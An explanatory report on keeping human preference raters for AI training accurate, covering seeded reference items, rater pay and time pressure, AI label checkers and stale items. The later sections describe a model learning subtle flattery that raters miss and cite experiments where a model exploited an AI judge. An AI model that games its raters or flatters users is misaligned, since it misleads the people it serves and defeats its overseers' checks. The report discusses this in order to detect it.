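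Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and that some contractors review the work of others. At this scale, experts have to pass their standard through layers of reviewers, who may share the raters' blind spots. The experts should test the reviewers with seeded items first, since one misinformed reviewer can mislead many raters.

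Reviewers focus much of their attention on catching people who use AI to do the work, and employers have dismissed several contractors for it. The practice is dishonest, and if hundreds of raters consult the same chatbot, they will also share its mistakes, so their labels will agree more closely while becoming less useful. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because people could then hide their AI use better. Secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but companies should keep these investigations separate from feedback on judgement, because raters learn from explanations and may otherwise get none.

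One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. Training would not prevent this, but seeded items would expose someone who did it consistently. They would less easily expose someone who did it occasionally.

Working conditions also limit what training can achieve. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those given estimated completion times, more than half said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. The union has an interest in these findings, and 160 people are a tiny part of the workforce, but a company can easily test the complaint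 about time by giving some raters longer for the same seeded items. If their accuracy rises, they already knew the standard and needed more time, and providing it may cost less than a training course.

Many remote workers in Europe and the United States receive no pay for training or meetings, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One worker spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. People who train unpaid have good reason to rush through the examples. In the budget above, paying for the course costs $20,000, or 4% of what the company spends on labels.

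Some vendors now use AI to check every label. Scale (2026), a large supplier of training data, says that its AI agents compare each annotation with the project's rules, while human experts set the standard and handle unusual cases. The company adjusts the agents' instructions until they do well on a set of ideal examples, and requires them to match expert reviewers before it uses them. It reports that AI laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass, but customer acceptance doesn't measure accuracy. With AI checkers, a few experts can supervise a very large amount of work, but one mistaken rule in the checker affects every rater at once. Raters will also learn to satisfy the checker, so random checks by experts matter here too.

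### Why reference items go out of date

Reference items can lose their value even if the raters and the standard stay the same. One reason is that items leak. When 167 people see the same item, some will discuss it. Contractors on OpenAI's projects already post examples in chat channels to ask for advice.

The model being trained also changes. Lambert explains that preference labels work best when the answers come from that model or a closely related one, because each family of models writes differently. Developers therefore collect labels in stages (14 of them for Meta's Llama 2), and labels become less useful if developers can't use them promptly. Reference items also become outdated, because items taken from an older model test whether raters can spot that model's mistakes rather than the current model's.

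Training on the raters' own labels makes this worse, because it teaches a model to avoid the faults that raters catch but not the ones they miss. In this invented example, raters notice 95% of crude flattery, such as calling a weak plan brilliant, but only 40% of subtle flattery, such as accepting a user's mistaken premise without comment.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with crude flattery | 20% | 2% |
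| Answers with subtle flattery | 5% | 15% |
| Share of all flattering answers that raters catch | 84% | 46% |

The raters are as skilled as before, but they miss more than half of the flattery in the new model's answers. If the seeded items all come from the old model, the raters will still catch 84% of the flattery in those items, and the company won't notice the problem.

The best recent evidence that this happens comes from experiments by Ye and Benton, in which a model learned to exploit an AI judge. Human raters might be harder to exploit because they can notice when answers start to sound alike, but they can't report faults they don't see.

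A company can guard against this by replacing some reference items with every batch of labels. Twenty-five new items a week would take the five experts in the example above 12.5 hours to score. Some should be random answers from the current model and others the answers the reward model scores highest, since a model that has learned to exploit the raters' blind spots will do so in those answers. The company should also keep a few old items that haven't leaked. If raters' accuracy falls on both old and new items, the raters have probably changed and need a refresher. If it falls only on the new ones, the experts need to find out what the raters are missing and write new training examples about it.
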